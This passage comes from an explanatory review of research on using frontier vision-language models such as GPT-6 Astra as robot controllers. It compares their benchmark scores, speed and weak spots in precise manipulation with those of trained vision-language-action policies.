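| RoboCasa GR1 | Tabletop tasks for a humanoid with many-jointed hands | 480 | 19.0% | 60.5% (OpenWAM-α) |

Astra had the highest score shown on RoboTwin and RoboDojo, and it beat the policies discussed for UniVTAC. On LIBERO-Plus, its score was too close to that of π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, to tell them apart, given that sampling error alone is about ±4 percentage points. Two other trained policies that the researchers ran themselves scored 84.8% and 85.5%. With the humanoid's hands, Astra succeeded less than a third as often as the best policy mentioned.

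Astra had the leading score on RoboDojo, completing 27% of its tasks. That is much higher than the 0 to 5.5% that earlier models achieved on arm tasks in Anthropic's tests, although Astra had more help. But a robot that fails at 73% of its tasks is still too unreliable to use in a kitchen.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The largest advantage Zhou and colleagues gave Astra was demonstrations in the prompt, consisting of video frames, written steps and a record of an expert's arm movements. They still describe the results as zero-shot because nobody adjusted the model's weights for the benchmarks. In a separate test on five hard LIBERO-Plus tasks, with 50 attempts per condition, the full demonstrations raised success from 64% to 86%. Written steps alone raised it to 78%. Pictures of only the start and end of a demonstration lowered it to 46%, perhaps because the scene in them differed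 from the one in front of the robot.

The trained policies had also learned from demonstrations, typically far more of them. The table therefore compares a general model given a worked example with specialised models trained beforehand. The comparison is useful to anyone deciding how to build a robot, but it doesn't show how well Astra can do a chore that nobody has demonstrated.

The Status tool also helped by letting a model that stopped too early learn of its mistake and continue, which a robot in a home could not do. This advantage over the trained policies is smaller than it seems, because a policy in a simulator usually keeps moving until the simulator registers success or time runs out, so it never has to judge whether it has finished.

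On UniVTAC, Astra also received touch readings and an exact depth map from the simulator. On five of the benchmark's tasks, Astra succeeded in 14% of attempts with camera images alone, 30% with added pictures from the touch sensors, and 50% when the software described the forces in words and numbers. The 72.5% result therefore applies to a robot with sensors that most robots lack.

The number of trials is a lesser problem. Zhou and colleagues ran 10 or 20 trials per task and took many of the competing policies' scores from other publications. When they reran some of the competing policies under their own shortened protocol, the results were close to the published ones.

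In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Astra more strictly on RoboDojo. They gave it no demonstrations and followed the official protocol of 50 attempts at each of the 42 tasks. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of attempts, compared with 19.3% for DM0.5, the best of 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard. Astra still led without demonstrations, but by less than half the earlier margin. This comparison isn't perfectly even either, because Astra's prompt described each task and its scoring stages, and the policies had not received that information.

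The two studies disagree about demonstrations. On 340 matched RoboDojo scenes, Zhang and colleagues found that a demonstration with images and hand positions lowered Astra's success rate from 22.9% to 17.9%, and a written one lowered it to 12.9%. They suggest that Astra may have copied positions that didn't fit the new scene, or that knowing the procedure doesn't help when the difficulty is precision. The demonstration's format probably matters too. Several groups are working on this. Among the other Astra systems that Zhou and colleagues cite, GPT-Policy adapts from demonstrations and feedback, RoboICL adds a lasting memory of earlier interactions, and RoboDawn combines demonstrations with a fixed set of discrete movements.

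### Decisions and movements

Zhou and colleagues labelled each task by what it demands, and many tasks have more than one label. Astra's success rates were:

| Demand | All five benchmarks | RoboDojo only |
|---|---|---|
| Task understanding | 73% | 31% |
| Generalisation to changed conditions | 59% | 19% |
| Memory | 57% | 57% |
| Precision | 36% | 16% |
| Complex motion, such as turning or pouring | 35% | 9% |
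| Long sequences | 33% | 17% |

The totals for all five benchmarks exaggerate the contrast, because every attempt with the RoboCasa hands counts towards precision and none towards task understanding. Without RoboCasa, the rate for precision rises from 36% to 51%. On RoboTwin, results on the precision tasks were slightly better than average. RoboDojo is the only benchmark with tasks of all six kinds, so its column is a better guide. Results there are still best for understanding and memory, but they are barely better for generalisation than for long sequences.

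Even the RoboDojo rates can't show whether Astra is bad at precise tasks or whether those tasks are hard for any robot. For that, its scores have to be set beside a trained policy's on the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues report them for RoboDojo's own five categories, which differ somewhat from the labels above:

| RoboDojo category | Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
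| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

Astra is behind in three of the five categories and leads overall because of the other two, in which the robot faces unfamiliar requests or conditions. The benchmark weights all five equally, and without the open-ended category, DM0.5 would lead 23.7% to 20.4%. Which system is better depends on how often someone will ask the robot for something new.

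The differences on individual tasks are even larger. Astra completed an equation by placing the missing symbol in 40% of attempts, while none of the trained policies ever did. Astra built a tower in 2% of attempts, compared with 78.7% for the best policy. In one recorded failure, it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one.

In a mahjong task, the robot has to match an opponent's tile. Astra chose the correct tile in at least one attempt but never completed the task, whereas the best trained policy succeeded 90% of the time. This fits the claim that execution is Astra's bottleneck. But it also counts against the strongest version of the division-of-labour hypothesis, because training on one game was enough for the policy to choose the right tile without a general model.

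Astra's memory looks like a clearer strength on another benchmark, RoboMME, whose tasks require a robot to count, keep track of hidden objects or repeat what it has seen. According to *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 attempts (92.1%) when it chose the hand positions itself. The best trained policy on the leaderboard scored 60.8%, and people scored 90.5% using a different interface. The policy's developers reported 75.5% after training it on nine times as much data, so more training data closes part of the gap. DM0.5 did better than Astra on RoboDojo's memory tasks, which suggests that a good memory helps less when the movements are difficult.

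### The jump from GPT-5.5 to Astra

Zhang and colleagues ran two other language models with the same software. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88% of attempts, and DeepSeek-Flash, which they tested less extensively, in 1.92%. Astra succeeded about 25 times as often as GPT-5.5, a recent and capable model from the same developer.

A jump of this size can come from a smaller improvement in the underlying skills. If a task consists of five equally hard and independent stages, an overall success rate of 0.88% corresponds to 39% per stage, and 22.5% corresponds to 74%. Astra would then be about twice as likely to succeed at each stage, which is still a much larger advantage than it has on most written tests.

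The carry-over hypothesis predicts that success will rise when a stronger general model controls the same robot, and here it rose a great deal. But nobody outside OpenAI knows what changed between the two models. If Astra's training included much more material on three-dimensional space, or recordings of robots, the jump would be evidence that such material helps. Either way, the result shows that a language model can control a robot arm.

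### Geometry, grip and fingers

To study movement separately, Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-GeoMotion, a set of 36 scenes with familiar objects and simple goals. The robot might have to carry a long bar through a narrow opening, stand a book upright in a slot, or push a plate around obstacles while keeping it flat. Without demonstrations, Astra succeeded in 4 of the 36 scenes (11.1%). In one failure, it moved a mango towards the right place but knocked over a vase. In another, the bar got stuck because Astra didn't coordinate turning with forward motion.

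With demonstrations, Astra succeeded in 18 scenes. It stored two mugs in all four mug scenes, up from none without demonstrations, but never managed to store a package in a drawer, with or without them. In the mug scenes, Astra could already make the necessary movements but had failed to find them. That is partly a planning problem, which a more capable general model might solve. The package scenes give no evidence that Astra could make the movements needed for that task.

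On the real robot, a single demonstration raised Astra's success from 10 of 25 attempts to 20 of 25. One task was to pour small objects out of a cup into a drawer. Without a demonstration, Astra sometimes kept trying to reach into the cup for them. With one, it poured every time, and once poured out two objects together, which the demonstration hadn't shown. Other failures could have caused damage. Astra knocked over a shelf while rearranging fruit and vegetables, and turned a wrist so far that the joint had no range left for the next movement.

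Zhang and colleagues had to stop their hardware tests because Astra's unsafe commands damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. They note that Robocurve's report, published with Astra's release, found strong performance on selected real-robot tasks. They add that Robocurve used a small, custom task set and a different interface.

Part of the problem is judging distance. On four demanding LIBERO-Plus tasks, Astra succeeded in 47.5% of attempts with ordinary images, 60% when it also received the cameras' position and lens data, and 67.5% with an exact depth map. In three examples, its own depth estimates were off by 2 to 4 centimetres on average. An error that size may be tolerable for picking up a bowl, but not for plugging in a charger. About a third of attempts still failed with exact depth, so more accurate depth perception alone would not be enough.

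Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026) point to another cause in *LLM4Robot-Bench*. They sorted 16 household tasks by the kind of contact each requires, built matching real and simulated versions, and gave Astra three attempts at each version without demonstrations.

| Contact required | Examples | Real robot | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip in the right place and align | Hang a hat, nest two cups | 80.0% | 66.7% |
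| Also control force during one continuous contact | Wipe a whiteboard, pull out a book | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| Also let go and make contact again | Unscrew a bottle cap, sweep up scattered blocks | 0% | 0% |

A robot hand can turn only so far, so unscrewing a cap takes several turns with a new grip for each. Astra could turn the cap a little but couldn't build on that progress. It failed all 12 real attempts at such tasks, which is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 22%. Real and simulated results matched closely, with the same number of successes on ten of the 16 tasks and a difference of one on the other six. This match has wider importance because most of the evidence on Astra comes from simulators.

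The same weakness may explain much of the poor result with many-jointed hands. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team had Astra command the finger joints of a simulated hand to turn an object already in its grasp. Astra never dropped a block in five attempts, but it was within the permitted distance of the target angle only 4.4% of the time, compared with 63.5% for a narrow controller that had learned the task by trial and error. Astra mostly just held on to the object, but to keep turning it, some fingers must let go and move while the others hold on.

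A small controller with no general knowledge did far better than one of the most capable general models. This is good evidence that the separate-bottlenecks hypothesis holds for finger control.

### MotorMind and the value of a fast model

The general model need not be the largest one available. In *MotorMind*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) controlled a robot arm with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a smaller model chosen partly for its speed. It answered questions about robot scenes in 0.28 seconds on average, compared with 8.7 seconds for Astra. But it was less accurate, choosing the right next action in 36% of cases, against 60% for Astra.

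MotorMind compensates with more checking. The same model divides the task into subgoals, proposes short movements such as "move forward by 12 millimetres", checks new images while the arm is moving, and assesses whether each subgoal is complete. If the arm has picked up the wrong object, the model can cancel the remaining movements. Removing the ability to revise the plan reduced the success rate from 66.7% to 36.7%, with no change to the model or the arm. A robot can therefore succeed much more often by recovering from mistakes, even if its individual movements don't improve.

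Li and colleagues compared MotorMind with trained policies on LIBERO-PRO, which changes tasks in four ways. The policy in this table is π0.5 after further training on the benchmark's own kind of data:

| Condition | MotorMind, no robot training | π0.5, trained for the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 66.7% | 98.3% |
| Changed wording | 58.3% | 98.3% |
| Changed objects | 46.7% | 95.0% |
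| Changed positions | 51.7% | 36.7% |
| Changed task | 58.3% | 23.3% |

The trained policy, π0.5, is almost perfect on the tasks it was trained on but fails most of the time when the objects have moved or the goal is different. MotorMind is mediocre throughout. π0.5 is ahead by 63.3% to 53.8% when the four changes are weighted equally, but objects in a home often move, so equal weights may not reflect how often a robot there would face each change.

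Without the extra training, π0.5 never succeeded on LIBERO-PRO. This may be partly because the cameras or controls differed from those in its training data. On RoboLab, another simulated benchmark, the Galbot Team tested a version of π0.5 trained on data from other settings, which succeeded in 36% of 50 attempts. Astra, controlling the arm directly, succeeded in 98%. Most of those tasks involved picking things up and putting them down.

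MotorMind's real-world tests also involved simple placement. It put a cube, a toy-sized piece of corn or a battery into a bowl or box in 114 of 120 attempts. In half of the attempts, a person moved or replaced something partway through. The 95% success rate is far higher than Astra's 40% on the two-armed robot, but MotorMind's tasks resemble the one on which Astra succeeded every time.

Replacing Qwen with GPT-6 Sol, a stronger and slower model, raised MotorMind's success on the original tasks from 66.7% to 83.3%. The rest of the system stayed the same, so the comparison directly tests whether general capability helps. But it used a single run, and the success rate for each group of tasks is a multiple of 10%, which suggests only about ten attempts per group, so part of the gain could be luck.

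Slowness remains a serious handicap for the larger models. Astra averaged 7.8 minutes per attempt on LIBERO-Plus, roughly nine times as long as the trained policies Zhou and colleagues timed, and 28.4 minutes on RoboDojo, more than ten times as long. On LIBERO-PRO's original tasks, MotorMind took under four minutes, while the trained π0.5 took about six seconds. MotorMind's shorter delays may explain why it succeeded in 80% of a small set of tasks with objects on a moving conveyor. Zhang and colleagues show Astra trying to grasp a moving object and missing it.

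### Combining a general model with a trained policy

A developer can also let the trained policy propose movements and have the general model correct them. Anthropic found that this made a competent policy worse, but the Galbot Team had more success with Astra and π0.5:

| Test | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten RoboDojo tasks, success | 15.7% | 26% | 48% |
| Ten tasks with many-jointed hands, average score out of 100 | 44.2 | 16.6 | 61.6 |
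| Fifteen mobile kitchen tasks, success | 22.7% | 33.3% | 38.7% |

The formula for supervision in the previous section explains why the results can differ. When the policy usually fails, a supervisor has few successes to disrupt, and the Galbot Team deliberately chose mostly RoboDojo tasks on which π0.5 did badly. The 15.7% is also a published score that the team reweighted, rather than the result of its own run. In the RoboDojo tests, 85.6% of the combined system's movements came from π0.5 unchanged. Astra mainly redirected the arm to the right object, recovered from missed grasps and continued when the task wasn't finished.

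In the kitchen tests, π0.5 helped Astra on single steps the policy had practised, but made it less successful on unpractised combinations of steps. On those combinations, π0.5 succeeded in 4% of attempts alone, Astra in 56% alone, and the two together in 36%. On the practised single steps, π0.5 alone and the combined system both succeeded in 52% of attempts, compared with 28% for Astra alone. With 25 attempts in each group, the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern is what the division-of-labour hypothesis predicts. A good supervisor would also need to recognise when to ignore the policy altogether, which Astra often failed to do.

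The combined system also uses less computing. Over 50 RoboDojo attempts, it used 625 million tokens, about 45% fewer than the 1.13 billion Astra used alone. This reduction is smaller than the policy's share of the movements because Astra still has to review what the policy proposes.

### General models as operators of any connected robot

The trained policies are still faster, and better at the movements they were trained on. Isola argues that general models could still change robotics sooner than better policies do, because they are easier to deploy widely. Developers now usually adapt a policy to each type of robot and run it on the robot, which takes engineering work each time. A general model runs in a data centre, already has the infrastructure to serve millions of users, and can use a robot as another tool, like a web browser. The robot's owner would only have to give the model access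 to the sensors and motors. Improvements to the model would then reach all connected robots at once, without new hardware.

His argument therefore requires only that a general model be good enough for many robots that would otherwise have no intelligence, even if it isn't the best controller for any particular robot. Astra's record gives this some support. With no change to its weights, it controlled single arms, pairs of arms and mobile robots, and in the Galbot Team's navigation tests it reached the goal more often than any of the specialised systems on all four sets of routes. The MotorMind result with GPT-6 Sol is a small example of a robot improving because its developers swapped in a stronger model.

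An operator of unfamiliar robots also has to work out how each one responds to commands. Zhang and colleagues tested this by interfering with the controls on eight pickup tasks that Astra could normally do. It succeeded in all eight with the camera images upside down and in four with the coordinate axes reversed. In one of these, it detected from the wrist camera that it had forward and backward the wrong way round. When every movement landed about 10 centimetres from the commanded position, it succeeded in three. These are very small samples, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether trained policies would cope as well.

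Isola concedes two limits, delay and reliability. Delay looks like the harder constraint for some of the machines he has in mind, since commands also have to travel over the internet. He suggests that a car might be as easy to control as a factory arm. But a car going 50 kilometres an hour travels about 120 metres in the 8.7 seconds that Astra needed to answer one of Li and colleagues' questions, so a model that slow could choose the car's destination but could not steer it.

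At least for now, hands with many joints are a problem for the idea that one model can operate any robot body. Remote access is another problem, because a factory arm that accepts instructions from an online model may also accept them from someone who has broken into the connection, a risk Isola raises in a footnote.

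## Whether a stronger general model makes a stronger robot policy

Giving MotorMind a stronger model seemed to help, but MotorMind used a general model with no robot training. A VLA's backbone is trained further on robot recordings, which could erase whatever made it strong. Researchers can test for this by giving several backbones the same robot training. If the carry-over hypothesis is right, the backbones with the best general scores should become the best policies.

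### How a vision-language model learns to move

The term "vision-language-action model" goes back to *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023). The basic procedure is still much the same:

1. Developers start with a VLM that has already trained on images and text from the web.
2. They collect demonstrations, which pair camera images and an instruction with the movements an operator made.
3. They convert the movements into something the model can output. RT-2 divided the range of each movement into 256 intervals and used a token for each. If a hand can move up to 5 centimetres in either direction, an interval is about 0.4 millimetres wide.
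4. They adjust the model's weights θ to make the operator's movements as probable as possible, by maximising the average of log π_θ(movement | images, instruction). With movements as tokens, this is the same next-token prediction that language models learn from.

A policy trained this way learns to copy the operator. The training measures how closely the policy's movements match the recorded ones, not whether the towel ends up folded. A small error can also put the arm in a position that never occurs in the recordings.

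Later developers mixed in more kinds of data. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence trained the policy that Astra was compared with. In the first stage, a VLM learned from several kinds of robots, from web images with captions and questions, and from examples that named the next step of a chore. The company had about 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing housework, which supplied only 2.4% of the examples in this stage. The second stage concentrated on housework and added spoken-style instructions from human supervisors. It also added an action expert, which starts from random numbers and refines them over several passes into a smooth movement.

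When it runs, π0.5 first writes a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the movement for it:

π(movement, subtask | images, task) = π(subtask | images, task) × π(movement | images, subtask).

The two factors correspond roughly to understanding and execution, and one model supplies both. Web data and verbal instructions mainly help the model choose the subtask, while recordings from other robots help it with the movement. The company reported that π0.5 could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes not in its training data, in sequences lasting 10 to 15 minutes.

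Black and colleagues also removed parts of the mixture to see what each contributed. Leaving out the web data made no significant difference to overall performance, but the policy did worse with objects it had not seen in training. This is roughly what the division-of-labour hypothesis predicts, since a robot can learn from web images what a colander looks like but not how to lift one. However, the backbone had already been trained on web data before robot training began. The test therefore shows what *additional* web data contributes, but reveals little about how much π0.5 benefits from its general model. Physical Intelligence also ran these tests on its own product.

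### Nine backbones and one training recipe

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared general models more directly in *VLM4VLA*. (A different Zhang team tested Astra on RoboDojo.) They turned nine VLMs, with 1.7 to 31 billion parameters, into robot policies by adding a network that made up less than 1% of each model. Every policy received one camera image and the instruction, but not the robot's joint positions. All the policies trained with the same settings on the same data.

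The researchers tested the policies in three simulators. In Calvin, a policy attempts five tasks in a row in a scene whose colours differ from those in training, and the score is the average number it completes. For SimplerEnv, the policies trained on recordings of a real arm and then attempted four simulated tasks, such as picking up a carrot or stacking a cube. The Libero test consisted of ten long tasks. Six of the nine backbones scored as follows:

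| Backbone | Parameters | Calvin, out of 5 | SimplerEnv | Libero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.1 billion | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.4 billion | 3.94 | 56.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.8 billion | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.1 billion | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |
| PaliGemma-1 | 2.9 billion | 3.51 | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |

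The four Qwen3-VL models come from the same developer and generation, so they are the best test of whether a larger general model makes a better policy. On SimplerEnv, success rises from the 2B to the 8B model, then falls to its lowest value for the 30B model. On Libero, the smallest of the four scores highest by nine points. Kosmos-2, the smallest model tested, has the highest score on SimplerEnv and the lowest on Calvin.

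Some of these differences could be due to chance. Each SimplerEnv score comes from 96 attempts, so 49.0% and 58.3% are 47 and 56 successes, a difference too small to show which policy is better. Libero had 500 attempts per policy, and the gap between the 2B and 4B models (279 successes against 222) is too large to be explained by chance variation between attempts, though training the same backbone again might have produced a different score. The 30B model is also less of an outlier than its size suggests, because it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time.

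Zhang and colleagues then compared each policy's results with its backbone's general score. For the Qwen models, this score averaged 18 benchmarks, including GPQA and the spatial tests ERQA and VSI-Bench. The correlation was 0.839 for Calvin, −0.358 for SimplerEnv and −0.194 for Libero. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line fit to the general scores accounts for 70% of the variation in robot performance on Calvin, 13% on SimplerEnv and 4% on Libero.

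With only nine models, the correlations are imprecise. The approximate 95% confidence intervals are 0.4 to 0.97 for Calvin and −0.83 to 0.40 for SimplerEnv. A moderate positive correlation is still possible on SimplerEnv and Libero. The general scores are also uncertain, because PaliGemma and Kosmos had results on only a few of the benchmarks and the researchers lowered their scores by an estimated amount.

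The high correlation on Calvin also needs some caution. All six Qwen models did better there than the three others, which by itself produces a strong correlation. Among the four Qwen3-VL models, however, the smallest did best. Something about how Alibaba trains its models may suit Calvin, regardless of how capable each one is. (Alibaba's Qwen team also took part in the study.)

These results are evidence against the simple idea that a stronger general model makes a stronger robot policy, at least for models of this size trained on modest amounts of robot data. None of the nine models is close to the frontier, so the results can't rule out an effect that appears only in much stronger models.

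### What the pretrained model contributes

The general model still matters. When Zhang and colleagues gave three of the backbones random starting weights and trained them only on robot data, the policies performed much worse. On SimplerEnv, the PaliGemma-1 policy fell from 55.3% to 14.5%, and the Qwen2.5-VL-3B policy from 48.0% to 15.8%. On Calvin, all three completed fewer than two tasks in a row on average, compared with 3.5 to 4.1 with pretraining. A policy therefore needs a pretrained model, but a better model doesn't reliably improve the policy. Perhaps all nine models had already learned the basic features of images and words that these tasks require.

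The researchers froze parts of the backbone, keeping their weights fixed while the rest trained, to find out which part limits the policy. Freezing the component that processes images lowered success on SimplerEnv by 21 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model, while freezing the component that represents words changed it by no more than three points. With its image component frozen, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still had 7.6 billion parameters to train, twice as many as the whole 3B model, but it succeeded in only 25.5% of attempts. The 3B model with nothing frozen succeeded in 48.0%.

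VLMs have seen few simulated images, which may be part of the reason, but an experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that it isn't the whole reason. They first trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict movements from photographs of a real robot, then built a policy from it with the vision component frozen. The policy succeeded in 45.7% of attempts if the vision component had been trained in the first step, 28.0% if only the language component had, and 27.6% if the first step was skipped. A model can answer most questions about a photograph if it can identify what's there, such as a mug on a table. To pick up the mug, a robot also has to detect exactly where the handle is and which way it points.

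Training on questions about physical scenes didn't fill this gap. Seven kinds of additional training, including pointing at locations, judging distances and predicting a robot's next movement from several options, were meant to make the backbone better suited to robots. Several clearly improved its answers, but all seven resulting policies did at least slightly worse than the original. One set of spatial questions raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score on VSI-Bench by about 15%, but the policy built from it completed 3.85 tasks in a row on Calvin, against 3.86 without the extra training. Another set raised performance on its own test by 60% and lowered the Calvin score to 3.76. A better score on a spatial question-and-answer test is therefore weak evidence that a model will make a better robot policy.

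Retraining the whole backbone can make a model forget some of what it knew. In *M²-VLA*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead froze the entire VLM and trained a separate action network that reads signals from every layer, whereas the network in VLM4VLA used only the final output. In simulation, when they reworded familiar instructions with synonyms, their policy succeeded in 66.2% of attempts, 29.4 points below its result with the original wording. OpenVLA, an earlier policy whose developers retrained the backbone, dropped by 64.7 points to 20.0%. The two policies differ in other ways, so freezing may not fully explain the gap, but the result suggests that ordinary robot training can destroy some of the backbone's general ability. If so, a strong model's advantage might be lost during training even though it would have been useful.

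### Reasoning about movement

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (June 2026), a study by researchers at Tsinghua University, Xiaomi and other institutions, found that stronger backbones did help under some conditions. It examines policies that write a short text before they move. This is the robotic version of *chain-of-thought*, the step-by-step reasoning that language models use on mathematics problems. The researchers varied what the text contained and measured success on VLABench, a set of simulated tasks that includes unfamiliar objects and instructions requiring common sense. Without written reasoning, a policy based on Qwen3-VL-4B succeeded in 19.0% of attempts.

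| What the policy writes before moving | Change in success, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The goal | −1.2 |
| A plan | −0.8 |
| The current subtask | −0.6 |
| General reasoning | −1.0 |
| Coordinates of boxes around objects | −1.4 |
| The next movement, in words | +4.1 |
| The hand's path, as points in the image | +4.8 |
| Movement and general reasoning | +5.2 |
| Everything, including the gripper's position | +8.2 |

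A robot told to put an apple in a bowl does better if it first works out that its hand has to move left and down, but it gains little from restating the task. General reasoning slightly lowered success when used alone but seemed to raise it by about a point when the policy also described its movement.

The researchers then trained nine backbones with and without the full text. Averaged over VLABench's five categories, the 2B, 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL succeeded in 18.7%, 24.4% and 18.0% of attempts without reasoning, so success again did not rise steadily with size. With reasoning, they succeeded in 24.6%, 28.2% and 30.0%. Two weaker models did worse with reasoning, with PaliGemma-2 falling from 19.5% to 14.0% and Florence-2 from 18.7% to 13.7%.

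The carry-over hypothesis is consistent with both studies. It would mean that the backbone contains general knowledge but standard robot training doesn't teach the policy to use it, and that describing the movement in words connects that knowledge to the arm's movements. But some of the new correlation could come from the added writing task rather than from better movement. Weaker language models write worse, and a policy that must write several lines before each movement will perform worse if it writes badly. The gains for the larger Qwen models are harder to explain this way, because these policies improved on their own earlier results.

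The size of the effect is also uncertain. Qwen3-VL-4B without reasoning scored 24.4% in the comparison of backbones but 19.0% in the comparison of texts. The training schedules may have differed, but that gap is larger than the gain from describing movements in words.

The robot policy ERVLA was developed using almost 2,600 hours of robot recordings labeled by software, which made mistakes such as boxes that jumped around between nearly identical frames. Policies that wrote out their reasoning got worse as more of these recordings were added, because errors in the text carried over into the movement. ERVLA learns from the written reasoning during training but usually moves without writing anything. On VLABench it succeeded in 53.2% of attempts, compared with 40.9% for a version that never trained on reasoning and 48.1% for π0.5.

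The team also ran 100 trials of each policy on a real robot. On simple requests, such as putting the blue toy car into a drawer, ERVLA succeeded 96% of the time and π0.5 97%. When the request was indirect ("put away the object that is not a fruit"), ERVLA succeeded 42% of the time and π0.5 31%. With about 25 attempts at each level of difficulty, that is a difference of roughly three successes, and ERVLA's developers designed the test. More strikingly, both policies were nearly perfect at the movements but failed most of the time when they had to work out which object was meant, so understanding was what limited them on these tasks.

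### Training general models to write movements

After GPT-6 Astra's results, some researchers tried to train smaller vision-language models (VLMs) to control robots in the same way, by writing movements as ordinary text. In *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built nanoAstra from the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. They cut more than 5,000 hours of recordings into meaningful steps and wrote each as a short command, such as moving the hand five centimetres along an axis or opening the gripper. Over a third of the training text came from general questions about images, to preserve the model's other abilities.

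They tested it on 50 tasks in the simulator RoboTwin 2.0, without any training on simulated images or on those tasks. Several untrained Qwen models attempted the same tasks:

| Model | Without step-by-step reasoning | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 3.2% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 3.4% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 4.0% | 9.0% |

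Making the model 44 times larger had almost no effect. The largest model uses only 17 billion of its parameters at a time, but it is still much bigger than the 9B model. Step-by-step reasoning more than doubled the success rate, whereas in Anthropic's tests it mostly made little difference. Robot training helped most, raising the 9B model's success rate to 17.8%. These results are close to what the separate-bottlenecks hypothesis predicts.

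The trained VLAs did badly on the same test. The best, LingBot-VLA-2.0, reached 10.8%, and π0.5 reached only 1.4%. This may be because the simulated robot or its cameras differed too much from those in their training. Guo and colleagues suggest that commands like "move five centimetres" are easier to reuse in a new setting than the dense streams of numbers VLAs learn from.

Astra scored 76.0% on RoboTwin with a demonstration in its prompt, far above all of these scores. General capability may start to improve robot policies at some level above that of the largest Qwen model, but OpenAI's undisclosed training data could explain the difference equally well.

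A second project, on a real arm, suggests how much robot data a general model can replace. In *VLMs are Native Action Models*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a VLM with 27 billion parameters to control the arm without any robot training. They drew the gripper's axes onto the image from the wrist camera and used a depth camera to give the model the distance to the surface ahead. On six fairly easy tasks, such as picking up a block, closing a laptop and folding a towel, the VLM succeeded in 79% of attempts on average. Policies built from π0.5 averaged 44% after 10 demonstrations of each task, 76% after 30 and 97% after 50.

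For easy tasks, the general model was worth about 30 demonstrations. It mostly failed on harder tasks, such as opening the laptop, hanging a cup on a peg and folding a T-shirt, until the researchers trained it on robot data. After such training, even a model with 0.8 billion parameters could compete with several VLAs. General capability seems most useful when robot data is scarce, and a modest number of demonstrations can make up for much of what a less capable model lacks.

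### The Robot Olympics

Those harder tasks are still simple compared with the "Robot Olympics" that the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed. His events have bronze, silver and gold levels, and include using a key, making a peanut butter sandwich, turning a sock inside out and washing a greasy pan. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes training the company's π0.6 model further on each task, with under nine hours of data for most tasks.

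The robots completed gold-level tasks in three of the five events and silver-level tasks in the other two. For example, one robot went through a self-closing door while holding it open. The two remaining gold tasks were impossible with the company's gripper, which was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a tool. On average, the policies succeeded in 52% of attempts and completed 72% of the steps.

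The company also trained a standard VLM on the same tasks, but without π0.6's broad robot training. It never completed a task, and got only 9% of the way on average. Both models began with general knowledge and saw demonstrations of the task, so the difference came from experience with *other* robot tasks. Physical Intelligence argues that this experience provides basic skills, such as holding a knife, that text can't convey. Policies also performed far worse when VLM4VLA removed web training instead of robot training.

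This is strong evidence that robot data matters for difficult handling, but it doesn't test whether a stronger VLM would have done better. The company doesn't name the VLM it used or say how many attempts each figure rests on, and it has a commercial interest in the value of robot training. However, it cautiously describes the results as initial solutions from policies that were often inconsistent. The results are also more credible because Holson chose the tasks, since a developer who picks its own can avoid the ones its robot is bad at.

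### How small changes defeat trained policies

High scores in familiar conditions can hide how little a policy has understood. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took ten trained policies, most of which succeeded in over 85% of attempts on the original Libero benchmark, and changed one aspect of the simulation at a time. Two of the better-known policies show the pattern:

| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
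|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Camera position | 15.8% | 59.7% |
| Arm's starting position | 6.6% | 37.2% |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% |
| Position of objects, or extra objects | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% |
| Image noise | 79.4% | 76.7% |

π0 failed more than nine times in ten when the arm started in a different place, a change that wouldn't trouble a person. Moving the target object also caused large drops in success, while extra objects on the table made little difference to several of the policies. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had mostly memorised where things were.

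OpenVLA-OFT lost only about 16 points when the researchers rewrote its instructions, but this is weak evidence that it followed them, because on one group of tasks it did nearly as well with no instruction at all. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, because the policy tended to carry on with the task it had practised. In training, the scene had usually been enough to identify the task, so the policy could do well without using the words.

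One reason better general models so often fail to produce better policies may be that the policy ignores the instruction, so the backbone's skill with language doesn't help. Testing the policy in the scenes it was trained on won't reveal this problem, which makes Libero a poor benchmark for detecting the benefits of general capability. With more varied tasks, or reasoning that connects the instruction to the movement, a policy that ignored the instruction would do worse in training.

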